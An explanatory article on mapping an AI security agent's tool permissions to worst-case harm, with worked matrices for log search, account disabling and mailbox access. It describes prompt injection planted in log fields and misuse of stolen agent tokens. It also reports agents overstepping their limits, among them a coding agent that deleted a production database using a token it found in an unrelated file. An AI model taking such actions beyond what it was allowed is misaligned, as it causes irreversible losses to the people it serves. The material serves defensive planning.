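# Mapping each security-tool permission to its worst-case harm when misused

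## What is a permission-to-harm matrix, and why do security teams make one?

A permission-to-harm matrix is a table of the permissions an AI agent could have in an organisation's security tools. Each row lists one permission, the worst harm its misuse could cause, and whether the agent may have it. The table is for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that chooses and carries out steps using tools the team has connected to it.

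Security Boulevard's trade article *Agentic AI in the SOC* describes a hypothetical agent that receives a high-confidence alert about suspicious activity on an administrator's account. The agent disables the account, ends its open sessions and cuts two computers off from the network. This would be a good response to an intruder, but the account belongs to software that runs a revenue-critical integration, and the integration stops. The alert was plausible, the response was standard, and the identity system accepted the command, but nobody had decided beforehand whether an agent may disable an administrator's account without asking.

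Many teams have not put these decisions in writing. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to a closely related table, cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and another 39% reported informal use with no policy. The survey covered generative AI in general, so the share that has decided an agent's permissions one by one is probably well below 41%. Zeltser points out that without a record, a team has to piece together what its AI may do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up.

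### The tools, and what an agent does in them

A SOC agent works through the same products as the human analysts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do there and lets the SOC intervene remotely. Prophet Security's *Automated Remediation in the SOC*, a vendor's guide, lists the usual interventions as stopping a running program, banning a file and isolating a machine from the network. An agent connected to EDR can read a machine's recent history and, if its permissions allow, can itself isolate the machine.

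The agent does most of its reading in a security information and event management platform (SIEM). *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for executives, describes a SIEM as software that gathers log data from across a network, analyses it and raises alerts. An agent searches the entries around an alert to work out what happened. A security orchestration, automation and response platform (SOAR) acts on alerts by running playbooks, which are lists of predefined steps such as isolating the source of an attack. An agent can start a playbook or do the same job without one. A playbook's steps are fixed in advance, whereas an agent working without one chooses its steps during the incident from whatever its permissions allow.

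An identity platform holds the organisation's accounts and checks sign-ins. An agent can use it to end a session, force a new password or disable an account. Device management software can configure, lock or erase laptops and phones remotely. An agent might use it to look up a laptop's owner or erase a stolen laptop. Some agents also find and remove phishing messages in the mail system.

AI tools appeal to security teams because they are fast. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) expects AI to sort alerts, piece logs together into an account of an incident, and sequence the response across identity, endpoint and network tools, with humans approving high-impact or state-changing actions. A July statement by ASD (2026) calls agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and attributes the new risk to the combination of autonomy, tool access and privileges.

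### Permissions and the harm they allow

A permission is a right that lets an account or program perform a set of operations in a tool; many products call it a scope. A response action is an operation that changes something to stop an attack, such as isolating a laptop. Permissions and response actions do not match one to one. For example, Microsoft requires the Machine.Isolate permission from any program that isolates a device through its EDR product, and the same permission covers releasing the device. So an agent that holds it to contain intruders can also put an intruder's machine back on the network. A list of permissions will include this risk, which a list of response actions would leave out, as long as whoever fills in the row looks up everything the permission covers.

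A permission can also allow much more than the task requires. Microsoft lists User.EnableDisableAccount.All, together with a right to read user profiles, as the least privileged combination for enabling or disabling a user's account. The permission defines an operation but doesn't identify which accounts the business depends on, so somebody has to supply that information from elsewhere.

Security practice sorts the resulting harm into three kinds:

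- Confidentiality harm means that someone learns what they should not. Logs routinely carry passwords, internal network addresses and user data, as *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) points out, so an agent that searches logs can expose them without changing anything.
- Integrity harm means that someone wrongly alters or destroys data or settings on which others rely. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries, gives the example of an agent with the job of installing software patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs while it is there. The agent's broad write access covers both, and the logs are gone.
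- Availability harm means that people cannot use a system when they need it. Addington, a researcher at California State University Long Beach, names the isolation of a domain controller, a server that handles sign-ins for a whole Windows network, as an outage that a SOC agent could cause.

One misuse can cause several kinds of harm. Deleting firewall logs, for example, compromises the integrity of the record and makes the logs unavailable to the next investigator.

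### Error, manipulation and theft

The agent may simply make a mistake, either by misreading the evidence, as in the opening case, or by reaching its goal in a way nobody wanted. In an example from outside security, ASD (2026) commented in August 2026 on a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that. Human administrators make comparable mistakes, but according to Security Boulevard, an agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in minutes.

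An outsider may also manipulate the agent through prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for commands, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to distrust them, which lowers the odds of a successful attack, but the underlying weakness may never go away.

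That weakness is a particular problem in a SOC, because attackers write a good part of what a SOC reads. Whoever probes a website chooses the address they request and the username they try, and the logs record both. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted instructions in such fields of synthetic logs and asked a model to classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. Averaged over the types of planted text and the three tasks, the manipulation succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence tried. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions mostly failed, while false claims of authority and imitated formatting worked much better. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and was old by 2026, and it had no tools to act with, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. But attackers can still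 use log entries to get instructions to any agent that reads raw logs.

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that is tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had the right to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

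Hardy's compiler could be fixed, at least in principle, by tying each right to its purpose. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and concludes that when a model can call tools, the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. A permission-to-harm matrix relies heavily on this conclusion.

An agent proves its identity to each tool with a secret key or token. Anyone who steals one also gets direct access to the tool and can send commands in the agent's name. ASD warns that this happens when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. It adds that the thief then bypasses any restraint the agent's behaviour would have provided.

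A more capable model should make fewer mistakes and may resist more planted text, but it can't prevent the harm from a stolen key. In all three cases, the only limit on the damage is what the tools allow the agent's account to do. The table is therefore organised by permission and records the worst case for each, where an ordinary risk register might record an expected loss.

A team that looked only at the harm column would grant no permissions, and an overnight intruder could continue unchecked until an analyst responded. Under the joint guidance from ASD, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and few response actions fit that description. In practice, a team decides whether to grant each permission by weighing the harm's blast radius (how many systems, people or records one misuse can affect) and its reversibility (whether the team can undo the effect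 faster than the damage spreads).

### What a valid credential proves

When the agent's command to disable an account reaches the identity platform, the platform checks that the token is genuine and that the token's own account has permission to disable others. Both checks pass in the opening case. They would also pass if an attacker had prompted the command by planting text in a log entry, or had sent the command using a stolen token, without involving the agent. Neither check shows whether anyone in the company wanted this account disabled for this reason.

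OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws the same distinction with an agent that processes invoices. To keep invoices moving, the agent tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent the task of signing contracts. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask first. Conventional software would stop because renewals lie outside its rules. An agent may pay for the renewal because it concludes that doing so serves its task.

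So the authorisation has to come from somewhere other than the credential. Misuse of a trusted agent also takes longer to detect because, as ASD notes, the audit logs appear legitimate.

### A three-row matrix

An invented company has 5,000 laptops, 400 servers and 5,500 accounts, some of which belong to software rather than people. Twelve of the servers are Tier-0 assets, the systems on which control of all the others depends, such as domain controllers. The company's SOC runs one agent and could give it five permissions: search logs, access mailboxes, isolate devices, disable accounts, and run commands remotely on laptops and servers. Zeltser suggests that a first matrix can have as few as two or three rows, and three are enough here to show each possible decision.

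| Permission | Worst-case harm | Kind of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | An attacker steers the agent to passwords and personal data in the logs and gets them out of the company | Confidentiality | Held: the agent searches alone, within limits on which logs it can see |
| Disable accounts | All 5,500 accounts stop working, including those of the administrators who would restore them | Availability | Approval-only: a person approves each use |
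| Run remote commands | An attacker runs programs of their choice on all 5,400 machines, the 12 Tier-0 servers included, and controls the network | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Never granted: the agent's account lacks the permission |

The company grants the log search in the first row because an agent that investigates alerts is of little use without it, and because the team can limit what the agent sees. Log search still carries risk. As OpenAI observes, reading may change nothing in a system, but a disclosure can't always be undone. Disabling an account is normally easy to reverse, which is a reason to let the agent do it, but that reason no longer holds if the agent has locked out everyone who could reverse it. The harm from remote commands has no useful upper bound, so the agent can't run them, though a human analyst still can.

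*LogJack* (2026), a study of prompt injection through cloud logs, proposes a very similar split, in which reads run automatically, changes need approval, and the system blocks anything that touches access rights or opens a command line. It argues that an attacker cannot run code or gain privileges through an agent that can only read logs and describe systems, whatever text the attacker plants. A strict team might treat disabling an account as touching access rights and move it to the bottom row. The example company requires approval instead, because disabling an account is one of the quickest ways to stop an intruder who has stolen a password.

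Each decision in the last column combines what Zeltser calls authority, meaning what the agent may do, and autonomy, meaning how independently it may do it. Zeltser grades autonomy on five levels. At the first level, a person does all the work. At the second, the AI only advises. At the third, it acts with approval each time, and at the fourth, it acts alone within set limits. At the fifth, it acts alone and people audit the results afterwards. The example company's agent has authority to search logs and disable accounts, but it can do only the log searches on its own. It has no authority over remote commands, so autonomy does not apply to them.

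Keeping the two separate lets the company change one without changing the other. If its analysts approve every request to disable an ordinary user's account, they could let the agent disable such accounts without approval, up to an enforced limit of three per incident, and still require approval for administrator and software accounts. This would not widen the agent's authority. Zeltser nevertheless treats the move from approval to action within limits as the biggest jump on the scale, because nobody then reviews an action before the agent takes it. The agent in the opening case was already working without that review when it acted on an account that an analyst familiar with the integration might have recognised.

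## How is the worst-case harm of a permission worked out?

The harm column in the three-row matrix came without its working. The row on disabling accounts, for instance, assumes that the agent can reach all 5,500 accounts and that somebody chooses to disable every one. A team arrives at an entry like that in five steps:

1. List every operation the permission unlocks, whatever purpose the team had in mind when granting it.
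2. List every target it reaches, such as machines, accounts, mailboxes or records.
3. Suppose that an attacker picks the operation, the targets and the moment.
4. State the confidentiality, integrity and availability harm separately, with a level for each.
5. Record the blast radius, the reversibility and the time to detection, meaning how long the misuse could go on before anyone noticed.

If the team assumes an attacker holds the permission, it doesn't have to estimate how likely misuse is. This assumption also covers honest mistakes, because an attacker can do anything that a mistaken agent with the same permission could. A team that lists only the operations it wanted the permission for can miss the most harmful ones.

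### A token for managing domains

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. According to Crane, PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The token could also delete storage, and the agent used it to delete the production data in nine seconds.

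Railway confirms most of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account. The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab says that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens limit which parts of an account a token can reach. One tied to staging would have helped here, but it would not have been limited to managing domains.

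A row based on the permission's purpose would have read "manages domains", with a harm of perhaps a few hours of broken web addresses. But a list of the operations it allows would have included deleting storage.

The case also shows how carefully someone has to make that list. Deleting a volume in Railway's dashboard started a 48-hour wait during which the customer could cancel, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Someone who tries the operation in the dashboard and records that it can be undone would therefore be wrong about an agent using the API. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume also deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that off-site copies survived and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable.

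PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware reports, citing a message from Crane dated 27 April, that Railway later recovered the data. Railway also extended the 48-hour wait to the API. But by then the rental firms had spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane had noticed the loss and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but this did little to help those firms. Detection and recovery therefore have separate entries in the fifth step.

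### Low, moderate and high

For the levels in the fourth step, a team can use a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, defines three levels of impact. Any one of the effects in a row below is enough to reach that row's level.

| Level | The organisation's work | Damage to assets, or financial loss | Harm to people |
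|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It performs its primary functions, but noticeably less effectively | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | It performs its primary functions, but significantly less effectively | Significant | Significant, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | It cannot perform one or more of its primary functions | Major | Severe or catastrophic, involving death or life-threatening injury |

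FIPS 199 rates information and systems, but it adapts fairly well to permissions because its levels describe how bad an event would be and leave its likelihood to a separate assessment. The standard counts the unauthorised destruction of information as a loss of integrity, so a permission to delete needs an integrity level as well as an availability level.

A system usually holds several kinds of information, and FIPS 199 gives it the highest level found among them for each of the three harms. In its power plant example, a control system holds sensor data rated high for integrity and availability, and routine administrative records rated low for all three harms. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because someone who learned how the system works could do more damage than a low rating implies.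 A security team can likewise raise a permission's rating if it writes down why.

The companion standard FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), reduces the three levels to one. If any of the three is high, the whole system is high-impact. NIST combines them because one kind of harm usually leads to the others. For example, the disclosure of a password is a confidentiality harm, but a thief can then use the password to change records or shut systems down. The highest level is therefore a sensible summary of a permission's worst-case harm.

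The rating is a poor basis for comparing two rows that are both high. Suppose the example company keeps two emergency administrator accounts that the agent can't touch. The worst case for the permission to disable accounts is still that nobody can work, which is high for availability, but staff could switch the accounts back on within hours. A permission to read every mailbox is high for confidentiality, and that harm can't be undone once a stranger has read the mail. FIPS 199 uses duration only to decide whether an outage is long enough to count as high. Past that point, an outage gets the same label whether it lasts an afternoon or a month.

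Under *RA-2 Security Categorization* in NIST's catalogue of controls, organisations that want finer distinctions can subdivide the levels. For a permission matrix, it is probably simpler to keep three levels, show all three harms, and write the recovery time next to them.

### Estimating what else would stop

To choose a level for availability, a team has to know what depends on the thing it might lose. Researchers took up this problem long before language models, because software that responds to attacks by itself can cause more disruption than the attack. Toth and Kruegel (2002), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms*, modelled a network as a set of users and services that depend on one another. Each user or service *e* has a penalty *p(e)*, which is the cost if it becomes completely unavailable. It also has a capability *c(e)* between 0 and 1, which is the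 share of its normal work that it can still do. To evaluate a response, the model applies it on paper, follows the dependencies to find each new capability, and adds up the losses:

cost of the response = sum over all *e* of *p(e)* × (1 − *c(e)*)

Suppose the example company is considering shutting down a database server during an attack. Its order system can't run without the database and has a penalty of 100 for each hour it is down. A reporting tool with a penalty of 20 can keep running at 0.6 of its capability, using yesterday's copy. Mail doesn't use the database, so it loses nothing. The total penalty is 100 × 1 + 20 × 0.4, or 108 for each hour. Blocking a range of internet addresses that also carries a tenth of the orders would have a penalty of 100 × 0.1, or 10 for each hour. If either action would stop the attack, the company should block the addresses.

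Toth and Kruegel were looking for the least harmful response to a particular incident. Someone filling in a matrix can use the same sum and the same list of dependencies to find the worst case, by trying different targets to see which makes the sum largest.

The sum counts only lost service, so a permission to read all the company's mail would score zero because reading mail doesn't stop anything from working. Kheir, Debar and colleagues (2009), in *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs*, extended the approach by tracing how security impacts, including loss of confidentiality, spread from one service to those that depend on it. Kheir, Cuppens-Boulahia and colleagues (2010), in *A Service Dependency Model for Cost-Sensitive Intrusion Response*, found that methods for assessing the impact of responses still favoured availability over confidentiality and integrity. Their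 model compares a response's collateral damage with the harm it prevents. They also remarked that response systems had been a secondary concern in security because nobody trusted them to change a running system.

The calculation can also include recovery time. *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (2019) adds up lost service and the cost of actions over a period, rather than measuring them at a single moment. In simulations on a sample network, this method kept services running better and at lower overall cost than an alternative that judged countermeasures by the impact of the attack. It kept services at about the same level as simply patching did, but at lower cost. For a matrix, this means that an outage costing 10 an hour for a week (1,680 in total) is worse than one costing 108 an hour for half a day (1,296), despite its lower hourly cost.

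All of these methods need numbers that most organisations don't have. *Survivor* (2019), a design for keeping services running on a compromised machine, uses labels such as low and high because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are missing. It acknowledges that these labels are open to bias. *REACT* (2024), which concerns cars, describes three kinds of cost model. The simplest assigns a fixed cost to each response, the second applies a fixed formula with some room for adjustment, and the most elaborate recalculates costs from live data. *REACT* favours the formula as a compromise for the limited computers in a vehicle, and scores the impact on availability as 0, 1, 10 or 100.

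A SOC has more computing power than a car but is about as short of data, so most teams can probably justify a scale of no more than three levels. The list of dependencies is still worth making, because without it a team can't tell which of its 400 servers the order system can't run without.

### Telling a recoverable change from a deletion

Reversibility needs its own rule because people disagree about which actions they can undo. Lenny Zeltser's guide, cited earlier for its autonomy levels, has a fairly strict one. The team lists every change an action makes inside the tool. If the agent could reverse all of them in the same tool, with the authority it already has, the action is a recoverable change, which the guide calls a "write". If there is even one change the agent could not reverse, the action is a deletion. Restoring from a backup or a quarantine store doesn't count as reversing a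 change, because somebody had to save that copy beforehand.

Isolating a laptop passes the test because the agent cuts off only its network connection and can restore it in the same product. Killing a process fails the test because whatever the program held in memory is lost, even if the service restarts by itself. Quarantining a file also fails because the file can be restored only from a saved copy, which the product erases after a set number of days.

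Quarantining a file is classed as deletion, even though the file can be recovered. Zeltser argues that a safeguard should not change the class of an action. If it could, a team might reclassify any dangerous permission by adding a recovery feature, and the matrix would be wrong whenever that feature was misconfigured. The permission's row should list the recovery feature as a safeguard.

Prophet Security, in contrast, treats killing a process as milder than isolating a host. Its guide calls killing one process on one laptop "recoverable in seconds" and isolating a production database host a business outage. The guide doesn't apply this ranking consistently, since it also puts killing a service process in its "high" class, along with isolating a production application server.

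Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Zeltser tests whether the earlier state can be restored, while Prophet's examples mostly concern how much stops working in the meantime. Isolating the database host is very disruptive but reversible. Killing a suspicious program on a laptop disrupts almost nothing, but it erases the program's memory, which may have been the only evidence of what the intruder was doing. A single "severity" score would have to rank one above the other, whereas a row with separate entries for blast radius and reversibility can describe both.

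Zeltser's test depends on what the agent can undo, but an attacker who controls the agent's account will not undo anything. To work out the worst case, the team should therefore also check that a person could reverse the change without going through the agent. Disabling accounts passes the test but fails this check if the agent has also locked out the administrators.

Railway's new 48-hour wait before deletion is a borderline case. During the wait, the deletion resembles a recoverable change because a customer can cancel it without needing a saved copy. After that, the data is gone. A cautious team would class the action as a deletion and record the wait as a safeguard, especially since misuse that starts on a Friday evening might not be noticed until Monday.

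### Harm before and after limits

A rating made in this way describes the permission as the tool grants it. Teams then add limits, and the harm that remains is smaller. OpenAI's August 2026 guide has three measures that help to keep the two apart:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can get at: the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and the destinations to which it can send things.
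- The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible once security controls are in force. OpenAI includes severity in this, so it is broader than the blast radius in a matrix row, which is only a count.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before somebody or something independent has to make another decision.

The reachable surface corresponds to the first two steps of the procedure, and the effective blast radius to a second rating made after the team has applied its limits. The maximum completed effect adds the question of where a misuse would have to stop. In the PocketOS case, deleting with the token required no further decision, so the maximum completed effect was the loss of everything the token could delete.

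OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company, but a person has to approve sending it. That approval limits what goes out in the message, but the records the agent has read might still leave through another permitted path. A team that rated the agent only by the step that needs approval would therefore set the confidentiality level too low.

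Only enforced limits should lower a rating. The PocketOS agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, and it quoted them back when Crane asked for an explanation afterwards. OpenAI also calls instructions alone a weak defence. Where a limit is enforced matters too, because an approval step that exists only in the agent's own software does not stop a thief who has the token from sending commands directly to the tool.

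### The mailbox row in full

The example company wants its agent to remove phishing messages from staff mailboxes, so an administrator gives the agent read-and-write access to all 5,000 mailboxes. The company uses Microsoft's mail system, where a very broad permission of this kind is *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.All*. According to its description, it allows creating, reading, updating and deleting all email in user mailboxes, including the contents of messages that are not drafts, without any user signed in. It does not allow sending email. The company keeps no separate copy of its mail.

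The job requires the agent to find a message and remove it. An attacker with the same permission could do much more:

- Confidentiality: the attacker reads contracts, personal data, legal advice and password-reset messages from the whole company. The lack of a sending permission is little comfort, because someone with a stolen token reads the mail directly and has no need to send it anywhere. The level is high.
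- Integrity: the attacker changes the bank details in a supplier's invoice after it has arrived, or destroys messages that the company needs as records. A large misdirected payment could be a major financial loss, so the level is high.
- Availability: the attacker deletes everything. The company takes many of its orders by email and couldn't process them, so the level is high.

Staff would discover these harms at very different speeds. They would notice empty mailboxes within minutes, but might not notice an altered invoice for weeks, until the supplier asked for its money. They might never discover the misuse of read access, because an agent that checks for phishing reads mailboxes all day and the logs would look normal.

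The company now applies three limits. First, it replaces the permission with the narrower Mail.ReadWrite. Microsoft's Exchange team has moved changes to a message's sensitive properties into the separate Mail-Advanced permissions, partly to signal that a program using them deserves careful review. Without those permissions, the agent can still remove a phishing message, but it can no longer rewrite mail that people have received. A company that rated Mail.ReadWrite before this change would need to list that permission's operations again.

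The company then limits which mailboxes the permission applies to. Microsoft describes an access policy that confines a program's Mail.ReadWrite permission to the mailboxes in one security group. The policy does not cover the Mail-Advanced permissions, so the company could not have used it with the permission it originally granted. Administrators commenting on the Exchange team's announcement asked for a way to restrict the Mail-Advanced permissions too. The company puts 4,500 mailboxes in the group and leaves out 500 that belong to executives, administrators and the finance, legal and personnel departments. A person removes phishing messages from those 500.

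Finally, the company keeps a copy of every deleted message for 30 days in a store that the agent's account cannot open or switch off. The times and levels below are the invented company's own estimates.

| | As granted | After limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Create, read, change and delete all mail, including received messages | The same, except that the agent cannot rewrite received messages |
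| Blast radius | 5,000 mailboxes | 4,500 mailboxes |
| Confidentiality | High: an attacker reads all the company's mail | High: an attacker reads most staff's mail, including customers' personal data |
| Integrity | High: altered invoices and destroyed records | Moderate: missing records until staff restore them |
| Availability | High: all mail gone for good | Moderate: a day or two of disruption while staff restore the mail |
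| Highest of the three | High | High |
| Reversibility | None for reading or deletion; altered messages only if someone finds them and knows the original | None for reading; deletions for 30 days |
| Time to detection | Minutes for mass deletion, weeks for an altered invoice, possibly never for reading | Minutes for mass deletion, possibly never for reading |
| Zeltser's class | Deletion | Deletion |

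The limits have removed the worst integrity and availability harms but barely reduced the confidentiality harm, because the agent can still read 4,500 mailboxes. The row is still rated high under the highest-level rule, so the improvement shows only in the three separate levels.

To reduce the confidentiality harm, the company could keep the security group empty and have an analyst add only the mailboxes that a phishing campaign has reached. With 40 ordinary mailboxes in the group, the company might reasonably rate the confidentiality harm, and the whole row, as moderate. The analyst's decision also limits the maximum completed effect, because the agent can't go beyond those 40 mailboxes until a person adds more. This works only if the agent cannot edit the group itself and somebody empties it afterwards. It also slows the clean-up, and more staff may open the message while the analyst is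 filling the group.

The company should keep the "as granted" column even after the limits are in place. If an administrator removes the access policy while fixing something else, the agent can read the executives' mail again that same day, although nobody has changed its permission. If the 30-day copy fails without anyone noticing, the availability harm goes back to high. Someone who sees both columns can tell that the lower scores depend on those settings and knows which ones to check.

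## How large an outage can isolating devices and disabling accounts cause?

A SOC isolates devices, disables accounts, revokes sessions and blocks addresses to cut an intruder off. All of these actions work by making something unavailable, so their misuse mainly harms availability. In the ordinary case, they work as follows:

| Action | What stops | What keeps working | Who can undo it, and how |
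|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Nearly all its network traffic | Its programs and files, and its link to the security service | An analyst with response rights releases it from the security console |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins, by people or by software | Other accounts, and for a while some sessions that are already open | An administrator who can enable accounts switches it back on |
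| Revoke sessions | Open sessions, once their tokens need renewing | The account and its password | Nobody can restore the old session, but the user can sign in again |
| Block an address or domain | Traffic to it from every device the rule covers | All other traffic | An administrator removes the rule |

Isolating one ordinary laptop or disabling one ordinary account inconveniences one person. An outage becomes large when many other things depend on the device or account, when the action affects thousands of targets, or when the normal way of undoing it fails.

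### Isolating a device

The user of an isolated laptop can still open the files on it but can't reach shared drives or the web. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the guide to its EDR product Defender for Endpoint, a team can leave Outlook and Teams working on Windows. Malware on the laptop may also keep running. *Isolate Endpoints from Network*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that isolation stops an intruder from sending commands or moving to other machines, but that automated actions that need no live contact may continue. Ransomware that is already encrypting the disk could therefore finish encrypting it.

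An analyst can order a device's release from isolation at any time, but the order has to reach the device. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that the Defender software on the device always starts the connection, so isolation ends only after the device next checks in. Microsoft warns that devices on networks with web proxies might not recover from full isolation. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN can't reach the Defender service once isolated. An administrator can download a script to release a stuck Windows machine, but it works only on that machine and expires after three days. Delays also occur with other security products. In *Unlock isolate from network computer*, a post on WithSecure's forum, a customer who had isolated a device as a test was still waiting for the release to arrive seven hours later.

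The harm from isolating a server depends on what uses it. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running many virtual machines on one physical machine, blocks the traffic of every virtual machine on it. If the example company ran its 400 servers on 20 such hosts, with 20 on each, isolating one host would cut off 20 servers, and a limit of five isolated devices would still allow 100 servers to be cut off.

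Even more systems depend on domain controllers. Suppose the agent isolates all of the company's controllers. A file server can no longer verify who is requesting a file, so it denies the request. The order system can't sign in to its database, so orders stop. In many Windows networks, machines also use the controllers to look up one another's addresses, so even programs that need no sign-in may fail. Most companies have several controllers, and losing one usually does much less damage.

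In the Microsoft forum post *Stop Defender isolating Domain Controllers*, IanFlood (2025) describes Defender repeatedly isolating a company's domain controllers because of a single detection rule. The administrator set the alerts to resolve automatically, but the controllers stayed isolated until somebody released them by hand. IanFlood doesn't say how much work this interrupted.

Microsoft has since said that when Defender's automatic attack disruption contains a domain controller, it blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic so that the server can keep working. Microsoft also says the newer automatic isolation feature covers only workstations. Both limits are part of Microsoft's own automation and may not apply to an agent that sends the isolation command itself.

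The isolation command also affects devices that Defender doesn't manage. When a program uses it on one of them, Microsoft treats the request as containment, and managed devices stop communicating with the target, which could be a router. An analyst who tries to contain a network device in the console sees a warning about connectivity problems and can cancel. An agent that sends the command directly might not get that warning. The example company's row for isolation should therefore list more than its 5,400 laptops and servers.

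### Disabling accounts and revoking sessions

The number of accounts disabled can badly understate the size of an outage. If the example company's order system signs in to its database with a service account, and the agent disables that account, all orders stop. An employee who can't sign in will call the help desk, but a program stops working without reporting why, so somebody has to trace the failed orders to the disabled account. An administrator can then switch it back on in a minute, but staff still have to rerun whatever failed in the meantime.

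The disabled account may also exist in two places, because many companies copy accounts from their own directory, Active Directory, to Microsoft's cloud identity platform, Entra ID. Appel's *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR* explains that Defender's automatic response disables the cloud copy as well. If an administrator re-enables only the cloud copy, the next synchronisation may disable it again.

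Microsoft also offers a less harmful alternative to disabling an account, called containing a user. The account stays enabled, but managed devices block the kinds of remote connection that attackers commonly use. When Defender contains a user automatically, the containment expires within five days. Ending it sooner requires the Global Administrator role, a highly privileged role that Microsoft advises limiting to emergencies. Fewer people can therefore reverse containment than can re-enable a disabled account.

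Revoking sessions is probably the mildest of the four actions, although under the strict test in Zeltser's guide it would count as a deletion because nobody can restore a revoked token. If an attacker ended every session on a Monday morning, most staff would just sign in again. If 2% of 5,000 employees had forgotten a password or lost the phone they use to confirm sign-ins, and each needed ten minutes of help, the help desk would have about 17 hours of work. Programs that rely on an employee's stored session would also stop until that employee signed in again.

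### Blocking an address or domain

A firewall rule applies to everyone behind the firewall, so one wrong entry can affect the whole company. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes an agent that wrongly decides a Microsoft update server is malicious and blocks its address. No computer in the company can then get security updates from that server. In another example, an intruder hides traffic in DNS, the service that turns names into network addresses, and the agent responds by blocking the DNS server. This stops the intruder's traffic but also makes the network unusable, because programs find almost everything by name.

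Staff would notice the loss of DNS within minutes, but they might not notice the blocked updates for weeks, because the computers would keep working while becoming easier to break into. An attacker planning to use a newly discovered flaw might well prefer to block the updates. The row for this permission should therefore include the intrusion that missing updates could allow and the resulting harm to confidentiality and integrity.

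Blocking a malicious site by its IP address may also block legitimate sites, such as a supplier's, because hosting companies often put many websites at one address. Blocking the exact domain name is usually safer. Removing either kind of block restores the traffic quickly, as long as the administrator can still reach the firewall's controls.

### The recovery trap

A reversible action can cause a long outage if it removes the accounts or connections that people need to reverse it. This happens in the example company's row on disabling accounts, where the administrators are locked out. Similarly, an agent that isolates every device also isolates the computers that the analysts would use to release the others.

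In 2026, Defender twice disrupted a tool that technicians use to repair computers remotely. Kaseya's incident report, *Datto RMM* (2026), describes how Defender mistook part of the tool for malware in May and quarantined it. The affected devices then appeared offline in the tool, so technicians couldn't use it to fix them. Microsoft had no automated way to reverse the quarantine, and staff had to repair the devices by hand. Kaseya reported a similar fault on 29 June, after another update to Defender's malware definitions. The devices could presumably still do other work, since they weren't isolated, but their owners had lost the quick way to repair them.

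The security vendor's own service can also fail. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a software flaw at SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, deleted critical network routes and disrupted its services worldwide. A customer who needed to release isolated devices during the disruption would probably have had to wait.

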